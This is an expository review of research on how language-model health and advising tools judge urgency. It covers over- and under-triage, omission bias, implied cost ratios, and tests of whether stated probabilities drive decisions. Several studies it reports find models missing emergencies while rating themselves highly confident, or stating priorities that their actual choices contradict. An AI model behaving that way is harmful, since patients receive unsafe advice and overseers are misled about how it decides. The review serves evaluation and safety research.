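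Linzmayer and colleagues report that the softer advice often opens by suggesting a call to the doctor or a visit to urgent care, and mentions the emergency department only later, in a list of warning signs. Someone who reads the whole answer may still go to hospital. But people often remember only part of what a chatbot tells them, so developers should make sure the most urgent instruction comes first.

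The percentages make the scoring look more certain than it is. GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges on 75–84% of a sample of answers, though the humans agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Physicians also disagreed widely on another 217 cases, which the researchers kept separate. A physician who reviewed 20 of the most disputed ones agreed with the panel's middle judgement on only 6. In close cases like these, it makes little sense to call a model wrong for picking the neighboring level.

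On AcuityBench's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5-mini gave advice that was not urgent enough more often than the other seven proprietary models, which is consistent with ChatGPT Health's failure on the asthma case. But GPT-5-mini was wrong about only 13% of the cases suitable for home monitoring, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT Health. Either the product behaves differently from its underlying model, or four scenarios were too few to measure over-triage.

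### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots leaned strongly towards urgency in mental health cases. The study tested 15 models on 112 vignettes in late March 2026. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4, as well as older models such as GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes, a consultant psychiatrist checked them, and 50 clinicians rated them separately. For each vignette, the chatbot received one long message containing all the relevant facts and chose one of four levels of urgency.

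The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, with an interval from 1.8% to 15.9%), each time advising assessment within 24–48 hours. In these cases they often identified that the person was deteriorating badly, but gave less urgent advice because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. Of the 786 errors at all levels, 763 were too urgent. The chatbots did worst on people who needed an assessment within a week, getting only 19.6% of these cases right, and four of the chatbots got none right.

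The models' ratings of their own confidence did not help find these mistakes. About 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

The researchers repeated the test without defining the four levels, asking for a one-sentence recommendation. The chatbots then recognized 96.2% of emergencies, compared with 94.4% when they had to choose a level. Unlike in AcuityBench, free text did not weaken the advice. The length limit may explain the difference, because a one-sentence answer has no room to start gently and mention the emergency department later. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that companies may also have trained their models to be especially careful about mental health, but did not test this. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.

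These results don't carry over to every health tool. The same paper cites a test of OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, on the original ChatGPT Health cases. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, a quarter of ChatGPT Health's rate, and all of its misses were on versions of the cases without test results.

### CARE-Bench: asking, waiting or sending

The tests described so far gave each model all its information at once. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) reveals the patient's information in up to three stages, using 500 cases adapted from medical dialogues and consultations. At each stage, the right response is to suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment, recommend urgent care or, unlike in the earlier tests, ask for more information.

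They tested 11 models on 269 of these stages, first with only the patient's words and then with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 classified the answers. The table shows the results for five models with the added instruction. "Unnecessary care" means advising someone to see a professional when the model should have asked a question or suggested self-care.

| Model | Urgent cases missed | Wrongly advised urgent care | Unnecessary care |
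|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9% | 0.5% | 44.7% |

Only 51 of the stages were urgent. GPT-5.5 missed five of them and Claude Opus 4.7 missed seven, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro, which missed 19, is more convincing.

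Models asked for more information in only 19.0% of the cases that called for it, and in 33.5% with the added instruction. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. This counts as over-triage, but it may result from failing to identify when one more answer would settle the matter, rather than from giving too much weight to a missed illness.

Hua and colleagues also limited each answer to about 225 words, which may have cut off some recommendations. They estimate the limit affected up to 14.3% of answers without the added instruction and 4.0% with it. The results may therefore understate the urgency of wordy models' advice.

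### Fewer missed emergencies, more false alarms

In CARE-Bench, models that missed fewer urgent cases tended to send more people to urgent care needlessly. Ranking the 11 models on each error, using results with the added instruction, gives a correlation of about −0.8 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Weilnhammer and colleagues found a similar correlation of −0.73 between missed emergencies and the overall lean towards urgency.

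A short instruction can make the same model miss fewer urgent cases but recommend unnecessary care more often. When Hua and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 to be brief, safe and action-oriented, its missed urgent cases fell from 19.6% to 13.7%, but its unnecessary care advice rose from 34.1% to 48.0%. GPT-5.5 changed in the same way.

The psychiatric study offers an explanation. The chatbots ranked cases by urgency about equally well, but differed in how urgent a case had to be before they recommended the next level of care. The researchers worked out a rule for relabeling each chatbot's recommendations, which might change "within 24–48 hours" to "within a week". When they applied the rules to newly written messages about the same people, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. The researchers still need to show that the rules work on new cases.

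Models also differ in how well they tell more urgent cases from less urgent ones, and a better model can reduce both kinds of error. In AcuityBench, the correlation between the two errors across the 12 models was only about −0.2 in the letter format, because the weakest models made many errors of both kinds. Claude Opus 4.7 had low rates of both. Researchers have tried to separate poor judgement of risk from a misplaced threshold by calculating implied cost ratios for the ChatGPT Health cases.

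Which side of the trade-off is better depends on the harms and on how common emergencies are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users need urgent care, and that the CARE-Bench error rates apply to them:

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases missed | 5 | 19 |
| People wrongly sent to urgent care | 157 | 57 |

GPT-5.5 misses about 14 fewer urgent cases and sends about 100 more people in needlessly. It does less harm overall if a missed urgent case is more than about 7 times as bad as a needless trip. If only 5 of the 1,000 users need urgent care, a missed case has to be more than 76 times as bad. The same model could therefore be sensibly cautious on an emergency helpline and far too cautious in a general wellness app. To judge whether a model is too cautious, a developer needs to know how many of its users are likely to need urgent care.

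The results also vary between tests, and nobody has explained why. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the fewest urgent cases in AcuityBench's letter format, while the Gemini Pro model in CARE-Bench missed more than most. Differences in model version, instructions and scoring may all contribute. It is safer to treat a tendency to over- or underestimate urgency as specific to one model in one setup than as common to a company's models.

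GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the newest models in these tests. Developers have since released newer ones, which may have lower error rates but don't necessarily have better thresholds. When Weilnhammer and colleagues compared newer and older models from four families, the share of emergencies recognized rose by 7.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4.2 for Grok, did not change for GPT-5, and fell by 3.6 for Gemini Pro. A hospital or company that switches models needs to run the test again.

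### Bias towards doing nothing

Over-triage and under-triage measure errors in urgency, but a model might also prefer doing nothing whatever the consequences. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. It could matter a great deal for timing decisions because waiting is always an option.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured language models' bias toward acting or not acting with 218 pairs of moral dilemmas. Both versions of a dilemma have the same two possible outcomes, but the default is reversed. For example, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In one version, a friend will kill it humanely if the driver asks. In the other, the friend is about to do so unless the driver objects. A model that thinks the deer should die quickly should say yes to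 asking in the first version and no to objecting in the second. The researchers count saying no to both as omission bias, because the model is choosing opposite outcomes just to avoid acting, and saying yes to both as action bias.

The researchers tested eight models in 2026 and later added five. The table shows the two models with the most omission bias in the main test, the two with the least, and three of the models added later.

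| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (added) | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 (added) | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o (added) | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

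Most of the models leaned towards inaction, and in each of three model families the larger version leaned that way less. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias of the original eight models but the highest action bias, so a low score on one bias doesn't mean that a model is balanced.

These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary questions because the researchers deliberately kept dilemmas on which different moral theories disagreed. The original eight models had an average omission bias of 30% on the selected dilemmas, compared with about 17% on a random sample of all the usable ones. The test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to say "no" to any question, because "no" always means inaction.

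Lee and colleagues also tested four prompts meant to correct the bias. Asking the original eight models to reason step by step cut average omission bias from 30.0% to 14.0%, but more than doubled action bias, from 6.2% to 14.3%. Asking for a general moral principle first had a similar but smaller effect. The other two prompts increased omission bias, to 40.4% when a model gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and to 56.7% when it imagined the situation with the default reversed. Both prompts had the model commit to an answer first, and the researchers suggest that it then used its later reasoning to defend that answer. A developer who adds a "consider the opposite" step to a medical advisor should therefore check that it helps.

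### Bias towards intervening

A study of student advising found the opposite tendency, toward acting. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, gave GPT-4o the records of 800 Open University students at four points in a course. At each point the model could recommend a call from a tutor, a reminder, extra material, a lighter workload or no action. On day 56, GPT-4o recommended some action for 73.5% of students, while Atkinson's reference policy, a fixed set of rules, did so for 29.9%.

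He calls this difference "intervention bias" and estimates that it would cause about 4,360 unnecessary contacts at an institution with 10,000 students. On day 28, however, the model and the reference policy recommended action at almost the same rate.

Atkinson later tried to correct a related GPT-4o setup that looked up student records. The new prompt said that most students need no help, gave examples where doing nothing was the right choice, and made the model's answers less random. The system then recommended action slightly too rarely, by 5.6 percentage points on day 56. He concludes that prompts can't reliably produce a chosen threshold. One attempt doesn't establish that, and the 5.6-point error was much smaller than the one it replaced.

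There are stronger reasons to doubt the size of the bias. The reference policy uses each student's final result, which no advisor could know on day 56. A student who went on to pass may still have looked at risk then. Nobody told GPT-4o how bad an unnecessary reminder is, either. If failing to help a struggling student is 10 times as bad, an advisor should act whenever the chance that a student is struggling exceeds 9.1%, and it would be correct to contact many students who turn out to be fine. Atkinson also works for a company that develops the alternative he favors, and some of the paper's accuracy figures conflict with its intervention rates. The study shows that GPT-4o recommends far more action than one strict policy, but not how much of that action was unjustified.

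### How both biases can be real

Both studies tested GPT-4o. It showed slightly more action bias than omission bias in the moral dilemmas, but in student advising it recommended action more than twice as often as the reference policy. The bias evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

One likely reason is that acting in the dilemmas often means doing something drastic to someone, for which the model would be responsible, whereas a reminder to a student takes little effort and is friendly and hard to object to. The options may also matter, because Atkinson's list has four kinds of help and only one way to do nothing. On Dong and colleagues' questions about everyday physical situations, by contrast, most of the models with a measurable tendency were too reluctant to act.

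The share of cases that need action affects which error shows up. About 70% of the students needed nothing under the reference policy, so a model had many chances to intervene needlessly and few to miss someone. In AcuityBench, half of the clear cases were emergencies, so a model had many more chances to under-triage. A model whose advice clusters around the middle of the scale will look too passive on a set of emergencies and too active on a set of minor complaints, as ChatGPT Health did.

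In medicine, it also isn't obvious whether caution would lead a model to act or wait, because sending a patient to hospital and leaving a breathing tube in can both seem cautious. None of these studies tested decisions about extubation or discharge, so a developer can't predict from them whether an advisor would tend to recommend removing tubes too early or too late.

A developer could easily adapt the paired design from the moral dilemmas by describing the same ventilated patient twice. In one version, no extubation is planned, and the team asks whether to remove the tube this morning. In the other, the team has scheduled extubation for 10 a.m. and asks whether to cancel. The patient's readings and the harms are identical, so the model should reach the same decision about the tube both times. Rewording half of the questions so that "yes" means leaving things as they are would show whether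 the model simply tends to favor one word. If it advises against removing the tube in the first version and against canceling in the second, it is following the existing plan instead of judging whether the patient is ready.

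## Telling poor prediction apart from misplaced priorities

When an advisor tells someone with an emergency to wait, the error alone doesn't show whether the model underestimated the chance of an emergency or estimated it correctly but weighted a needless hospital trip almost as heavily as a missed emergency. Better medical knowledge would fix the first problem but not the second. Stating the harms clearly may fix the second, but if the probabilities are wrong, it mostly changes how many people the advisor sends to the hospital rather than how well it picks out those who need to go.

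### A test in four steps

The test uses only ordinary questions and answers, so a hospital can run it on a commercial model without access to its inner workings. The hospital needs a set of cases, preferably ones whose urgency doctors have already agreed on.

1. Ask for the probability alone. Describe the case and ask how likely it is that the patient needs emergency care. Leave out the harms and the choices, because either could change the number.
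2. Ask for the decision in a fresh conversation. Describe the same case and ask whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. In a new conversation, the model can't adjust its choice to match the number it gave earlier.
3. Work out the implied cost ratio, which is the cost ratio that best explains the choices given the stated probabilities. A model that starts sending people in at 10% behaves as if a missed emergency were nine times as harmful as a needless trip.
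4. State a cost ratio, repeat the second step and fit the choices again. If the model follows instructions, the implied ratio should move to the stated one.

The doctors' labels show whether the probabilities from the first step are accurate. The later steps don't need labels, because they compare the model's choices with its own numbers.

### Ten invented cases

Suppose two advisors assess the same ten patients, five of whom need emergency care. They give identical advice.

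| Case | Advisor A's probability | Advisor B's probability | Advice from both | Needs emergency care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | Wait | No |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | Wait | No |
| 3 | 20% | 12% | Wait | No |
| 4 | 30% | 2% | Wait | Yes |
| 5 | 35% | 22% | Go now | No |
| 6 | 45% | 4% | Wait | Yes |
| 7 | 50% | 30% | Go now | No |
| 8 | 60% | 55% | Go now | Yes |
| 9 | 70% | 70% | Go now | Yes |
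| 10 | 75% | 85% | Go now | Yes |

Both advisors miss cases 4 and 6 and needlessly send in cases 5 and 7, so we need to compare their probabilities to tell them apart. There are 25 ways to pair a patient who needs emergency care with one who doesn't. Advisor A gives the higher probability to the patient who needs it in 22 of those pairs, an AUC of 0.88. Advisor B does so in only 15, an AUC of 0.60, which is not much better than guessing.

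Their priorities also differ. Advisor A sends in a patient at 35% but tells another to wait at 45%, so no single threshold fits all ten choices. The best-fitting threshold is 0.40, which implies a cost ratio of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. Advisor B tells patients to wait at 12% and below and sends them in at 22% and above. Any threshold between those values fits all of B's choices, so B's cost ratio is between 3.5 and 7.3.

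Suppose the hospital considers a missed emergency five times as harmful as a needless trip, which gives a threshold of 0.167. If Advisor A follows an instruction to use that ratio, it will send in cases 3 to 10, catching both emergencies it had missed but adding one needless trip. The same instruction would not change Advisor B's decisions, because B already behaves that way. B would need a ratio of at least 49 to catch cases 4 and 6 with its current predictions, and it would then send in all ten patients. It needs better predictions, which might come from a stronger model or from asking about a symptom it has overlooked.

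Ten cases are enough to show the method but far too few for a real test, because changing one answer could change the implied ratio considerably.

### How the fit works and what it can't identify

The usual way to fit the ratio is a logit model, which economists use to infer what people value from what they choose. It assumes that the advisor usually picks the option with the lower expected harm, but sometimes slips, and slips more often when the two options are close. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, set out a version with three options. With only two options, it becomes:

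Chance of sending the patient in = 1 / (1 + e^−D), where D = p × C_FN − (1 − p) × C_FP

D is the expected harm of waiting minus the expected harm of sending the patient in. When D is zero, the advisor has a 50% chance of sending the patient in. A computer searches for the values of C_FN and C_FP that make the observed choices most likely. For Advisor A, C_FN is about 8.9 for a missed emergency and C_FP is about 5.9 for a needless trip. With these values, the fitted advisor would send in 81% of patients whose stated probability of an emergency is 50%, but only 5% of those at 20%.

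Only the ratio of those two numbers, 1.5, reflects the advisor's priorities. If both numbers were twice as large, they would describe an advisor that had the same priorities but mistakenly acted against them less often. The fit therefore can't show how bad the advisor considers a missed emergency in absolute terms.

It also assumes that the advisor acts on the probabilities it states. If Advisor A's choices depended on probabilities half as large as the ones it states, its real threshold would be 0.20 and its cost ratio would be 4. And if an advisor makes the same choice in every case, the fit gives only a limit on the ratio, so an advisor that always chooses "go now" might have a cost ratio of 20 or 2,000.

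Timing decisions add another difficulty because the formula treats the choice as final. In the worked extubation example, a failed extubation was ten times as harmful as an unnecessary day on the ventilator. With an informative test due the next day, the best policy was to remove the tube only if the chance of success was above 78%. Fitting the one-shot formula to an advisor that followed this policy would suggest that it treated a failed extubation as only about 3.5 times as harmful. The advisor's priorities would be right, but the estimate would also reflect the value of waiting and the further ventilation that unready patients need anyway. To avoid this, a developer can test the advisor on cases where the prompt rules out a later decision, or fit the full calculation with waiting as a separate option.

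### The ChatGPT Health cases again

In July 2026, Yamin and colleagues ran the four-step test on the cases from the ChatGPT Health study. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, each at three levels of reasoning. The version of ChatGPT Health in the original study was no longer available, so they used GPT-5-mini, its reported underlying model, in its place. Of the six models, GPT-5-mini's decisions also most closely matched the product's published ones.

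The researchers' main analysis covered 576 case variants, 64 of them emergencies. With high reasoning, the models' probabilities ranked the cases very well (AUCs from 0.95 to 0.99). ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, while the other models in the main comparison caught 94–100%, with rates of 12–28%. Since GPT-5-mini could tell the emergencies apart, the researchers argue that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference against needless referrals rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

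The effect of stating the harms supports this explanation. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it sent in rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral normally adds some needless referrals, so the instruction may also have made the model's choices more consistent with its own probabilities.

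#### The gap that priorities don't explain

Even allowing for its low false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than it could have by applying a single threshold to GPT-5-mini's probabilities. No relative weighting of missed emergencies and false alarms can account for that difference. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have weighted the two errors consistently. Its instructions or safeguards, which outsiders can't check, may also have contributed.

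The comparison has other weaknesses. The 64 emergencies are all variants of the same two scenarios, so an AUC of 0.99 doesn't show that a model would recognize other emergencies equally well. A second analysis used all 1,248 variants, including the textbook emergencies, and counted borderline cases as emergencies. The AUCs were lower but still high, at 0.88 to 0.94. The researchers also asked a yes-or-no question about going to the emergency department, while the original study offered four levels of urgency. Given how much the answer format affected the asthma case, some of the difference between ChatGPT Health and the other models may come from this change in format.

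#### Default priorities and steering

When nobody stated the harms, the implied cost ratios varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning. All of them favored safety, some moderately and some strongly. This seems to contradict the finding that ChatGPT Health leaned toward waiting. The reason may be that the fit compares each model's choices with its own probabilities, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. A high implied cost ratio therefore doesn't guarantee safe advice. A model that estimates a 10% risk when the true risk is 40% can recommend emergency care whenever its estimate reaches 15%, which looks very cautious, and still miss many emergencies.

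The researchers then gave the models seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed them closely across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off hardly responded to them. The two Claude models always shifted in the right direction, but by less than instructed, especially at the extremes. Giving the models a probability threshold instead of a ratio produced similar results.

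Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model. A hospital, for example, can collect cases that its own clinicians have reviewed, decide how many times as bad a missed emergency is as a needless trip, and test different thresholds on the model's stated probabilities to find the one that does the least harm. If a missed emergency is five times as bad, the best threshold for Advisor A is between 0.20 and 0.30, rather than the formula's 0.167. With a threshold in that range, Advisor A catches every emergency and causes two needless trips instead of three. This method corrects for a model that consistently overstates or understates risk, as long as the model still ranks cases well by risk and its pattern of error doesn't change.

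### Asking a model how it weighs the harms

Asking the model how it weighs the two errors would be simpler. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tried this in the revealed-preferences study, which covered four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so the researchers estimated a penalty for deferring as well as for each error. They then checked how often each model's choices matched those implied by the penalties it described, and how often they matched those implied by the fitted penalties.

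| Model | Own description, in general | Own description, for the specific case | Costs fitted to its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The models often gave missed diagnoses more weight, relative to false alarms, in their stated priorities than in their choices. A developer who relied on those stated priorities might wrongly conclude that a model was suitably cautious.

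The comparison somewhat favors the fitted costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same choices used to test them. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a fit can match that behavior by setting the cost of deferral near zero. This probably explains the most extreme result, for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes task, where the model's own description matched none of its choices and the fitted costs matched 98.6%. For Llama 4 Scout, the case-specific description did almost as well as the fit, mainly because the fit was poor.

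These models were also harder to steer than the newer ones in the triage study. Stating the costs usually moved the implied ratios in the right direction, but some moved too little and others too much. The ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25.0% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 did worst on this measure.

#### Changing one part can change the other

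If probabilities and priorities were fully separate, giving a model a better probability would improve its choices without affecting how it weighed the harms. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding the true probability to the prompt. The models became more decisive, as if they were giving more weight to the harm of deferring. The researchers had predicted how much each model would benefit, assuming its priorities stayed the same, but the predicted and actual benefits were negatively correlated (−0.26). When they also allowed for the change in priorities, the correlation rose to 0.75.

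Stating the costs had a more predictable effect. The correlation was 0.56 when the researchers assumed that the model fully adopted the stated costs, and 0.91 when they used the costs it seemed to adopt. A hospital that adds a risk score to a language model's prompt should therefore repeat the whole test, because the score may change the model's threshold as well as the information it has.

### Small models and the effect of stating the stakes

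Many hospitals can't send patient records to an outside company and may want a small model that runs on their own computers. The October 2026 fine-tuning study by Yamin and colleagues tested six such models, three from Gemma 4 and three from Qwen3.5, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The cases came from 20 public datasets covering medicine, finance, education and other fields.

In one example, a model must decide whether to offer academic support to a 27-year-old student who has passed none of the first-year courses. Unneeded support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 0.091. The researchers first asked the model five times for this probability, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. They then added the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. Adding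 the costs didn't change the evidence about the student, so the probability should have stayed the same.

When the models gave short answers, seeing the costs shifted their probability estimates by 16 to 24 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for ordinary random variation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding a worked example didn't reliably reduce the shift. A shift of that size can easily change the advice. If the threshold for acting is 16.7%, a model that puts the risk at 10% before it sees the costs and 30% afterwards should advise waiting the first time and acting the second.

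The models also misapplied the costs. Between a quarter and a half of their short-answer decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response, and larger models did only slightly better. For the three strongest models, reasoning step by step cut that share to 5–8%.

The researchers then trained the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the decision that followed from it. After training on short answers, every model contradicted itself less often, and its probabilities moved by only 2 to 12 points when the costs appeared. Training with written-out reasoning worked best on familiar kinds of problem, where the three strongest models misapplied the costs less than 2% of the time. The models had more trouble when the costs came in a new form. When training left out a whole type of problem, such as bets and trades, models trained on short answers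 still contradicted themselves on 16–43% of problems of that type.

This training makes a model more consistent without making its predictions more accurate. The researchers deliberately never showed the models what had happened to the student or patient. A model that underestimates the risk of sepsis would still underestimate it after training, and would act on that mistake more consistently.

#### Recognizing a missing cost

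In another test, the researchers removed one or both costs from half the cases. They replaced each removed sentence with an irrelevant one of the same length so that the prompt didn't look incomplete. In the student's case, they replaced the cost of giving support needlessly with a note that the support takes about 45 minutes. The right response to these cases was to state the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

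With short answers, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11–43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. But the trained models still misapplied the costs in 12–27% of the cases where nothing was missing. Yamin and colleagues got better results by splitting the work between two trained models. One checked whether both costs were present and passed complete cases to the other, which had learned only to make decisions. This arrangement was the most accurate overall for five of the six models, handling 88–99% of cases correctly.

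#### Training one part doesn't repair the other

In most medical cases, people know what happened but not how probable it was. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial problems with exactly known probabilities, which makes it possible to divide the avoidable harm in each decision into a part caused by a wrong probability estimate and a part caused by a choice that didn't follow from the stated probability.

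Suppose the true chance of an emergency is 30%, a missed emergency does 5 units of harm, and a needless trip does 1. The expected harm is 0.7 units if the patient is sent in and 1.5 if the patient waits, so waiting adds 0.8 units of avoidable expected harm.

| Stated probability | Advice | Harm from the probability | Harm from the choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wait | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
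| 30% | Wait | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10% | Go now | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

In the last row, the advisor makes two mistakes that cancel out. If a developer trained it to follow its own stated probabilities, it would start telling this patient to wait.

Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways on artificial data, weather forecasts and clinical notes. Rewarding the model for accurate probabilities made its probabilities more accurate but improved its decisions, which were requested separately, much less. Rewarding it for good decisions improved its decisions but made its stated probabilities only slightly more accurate. Training on a mixture of both kinds of example improved both. The pattern was broadly the same in a Llama model. Developers who want both good probabilities and good decisions should therefore train for both.

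### Is the stated probability the one behind the choice?

The main objection to this approach is that the probability a model states may have little to do with how it decides. If so, the implied cost ratio is calculated from the wrong probabilities, and an evaluator could mistake an error in the model's predictions for a problem with its priorities, or the reverse.

#### Evidence that they come apart

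In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged up to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. But raising the penalty barely changed the models' behavior, and they answered almost every question even when their stated confidence was much lower. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

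Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' real confidence may differ from their stated confidence. That could explain some of the answers, but probably not all of them. A model would need 99% confidence to justify answering at a penalty of 100, and these models got most of the hardest questions wrong. It seems more likely that they ignored the penalty. Their stated confidence also didn't change with the penalty, unlike the small models' probabilities in the fine-tuning study, so stating the stakes doesn't distort every model's numbers.

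In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), models received fabricated evidence about questions that nobody could answer. The share of cases in which they committed to an action rose by 48 percentage points, while their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%. A developer who checked only the probabilities would have missed the change in behavior. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) also found that models' stated beliefs and moves could disagree in a game with hidden information, and cites similar results for betting and tool use.

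*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection on the same four diagnostic tasks as the revealed-preferences study. If a model's stated probability includes everything it uses to judge the patient's condition, also knowing its choice shouldn't improve predictions of the diagnosis. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choice added some information, so the models were in effect acting on something their stated probabilities left out. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, though, adding the choice reduced prediction error by only about 5–6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

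#### Evidence that they are closely linked

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, including bets and choices with stated costs. The cases involved screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden identities and the results of social science experiments. The most capable models' answers to some of the questions predicted their answers to the rest well, which shouldn't happen if a model has no consistent view of a case. A single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power that the researchers got from using all the other answers.

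Weaker models were less consistent, and their thresholds changed with the wording. They often needed a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the action as a bet, even when the costs were equivalent. Their implied cost ratio from one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

Those results show that stated probabilities predict choices, but not that the two share a cause. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, came closer to showing a shared cause by changing a model's internal activity. They found a pattern in Gemma 3 27B that differed between confident and unconfident answers, then changed its strength while the model decided whether to answer. The model declined less often when they strengthened the pattern and more often when they weakened it. In all four models they tested, stated confidence also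 helped predict when the model would decline, even after they controlled for the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. But stated confidence captured only part of the internal signal, and the study used four-option factual questions, not medical cases.

#### Using the test despite the doubt

The evidence suggests that the probability a model states is a useful but incomplete guide to what drives its choice, at least for the strongest models. The evidence is much weaker for small or older models. A developer can check a particular model by asking for the probability several times and in different wordings. Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variation in repeated answers about the same case came from differences in the reasoning before each answer, so a probability stated in one conversation may not match the reasoning behind a decision in another.

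Averaging several answers reduces this problem. In the revealed-preferences study, averaging five answers changed the implied cost ratios by less than 2%, and adding random errors of about 10% to the probabilities changed them by at most 2.5%. Neither check would detect a model that consistently states half the probability it acts on. To detect one, the developer can test whether the model's choices help predict the true outcome once the stated probability is known, as Yamin and colleagues did.

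The objection matters less when a developer applies the threshold outside the model, because the stated probability then only has to predict what happens to patients. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, this improved all ten models' scores on the hardest questions when the penalty was 10 or more. All ten would still have scored better, some much better, by never answering, because their stated confidence was far too high. An outside threshold can replace a model's priorities, but developers still need real outcomes to choose the threshold.

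## Scoring advice as a case unfolds

Suppose two advisors both recommend moving a deteriorating ward patient to intensive care, one at 10 a.m. and the other at 6 p.m. An evaluator who checks only the final recommendations will give them the same mark, even if the later one came too late to help. To judge timing, the evaluator has to follow the case hour by hour and check whether each recommendation came when acting on it would have helped.

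### Deadlines, lead time and charges

The evaluator starts by marking the last moment when action would still help. The advice has to come earlier because staff need time to respond. In the AKIKI trial, for example, kidney replacement typically began almost five hours after a trigger, so advice at 3 p.m. would usually have been too late for a patient who needed to start treatment by 6 p.m.

Lead time is how far ahead of the deadline the advice came. Once staff have enough time to act, extra hours add little, and earlier advice usually rests on weaker evidence. An advisor could also get long lead times by recommending action for every patient on arrival. The evaluator therefore has to penalize false alarms, where the patient never needed the action, and needlessly early action, such as moving a patient to intensive care a day before he needs it.

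### The PhysioNet sepsis score

Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe an early attempt to combine all of this in one number. In 2019 PhysioNet, which shares medical data for research, ran a competition in which 104 teams submitted programs to predict sepsis in intensive care patients. Every hour, a program either raised an alert or stayed silent, and received points for that hour:

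| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before sepsis begins | −0.05 | 0 |
| From 12 to 6 hours before | Rises from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| From 6 hours before to 3 hours after | Falls from 1 to 0 | Falls from 0 to −2 |
| Patient never develops sepsis | −0.05 | 0 |

The points change linearly within each range. Mohammad, Arunachalam and colleagues (2024) used the same function at a New York hospital and list its main values in *Early Prediction of Onset of Sepsis in Clinical Setting*.

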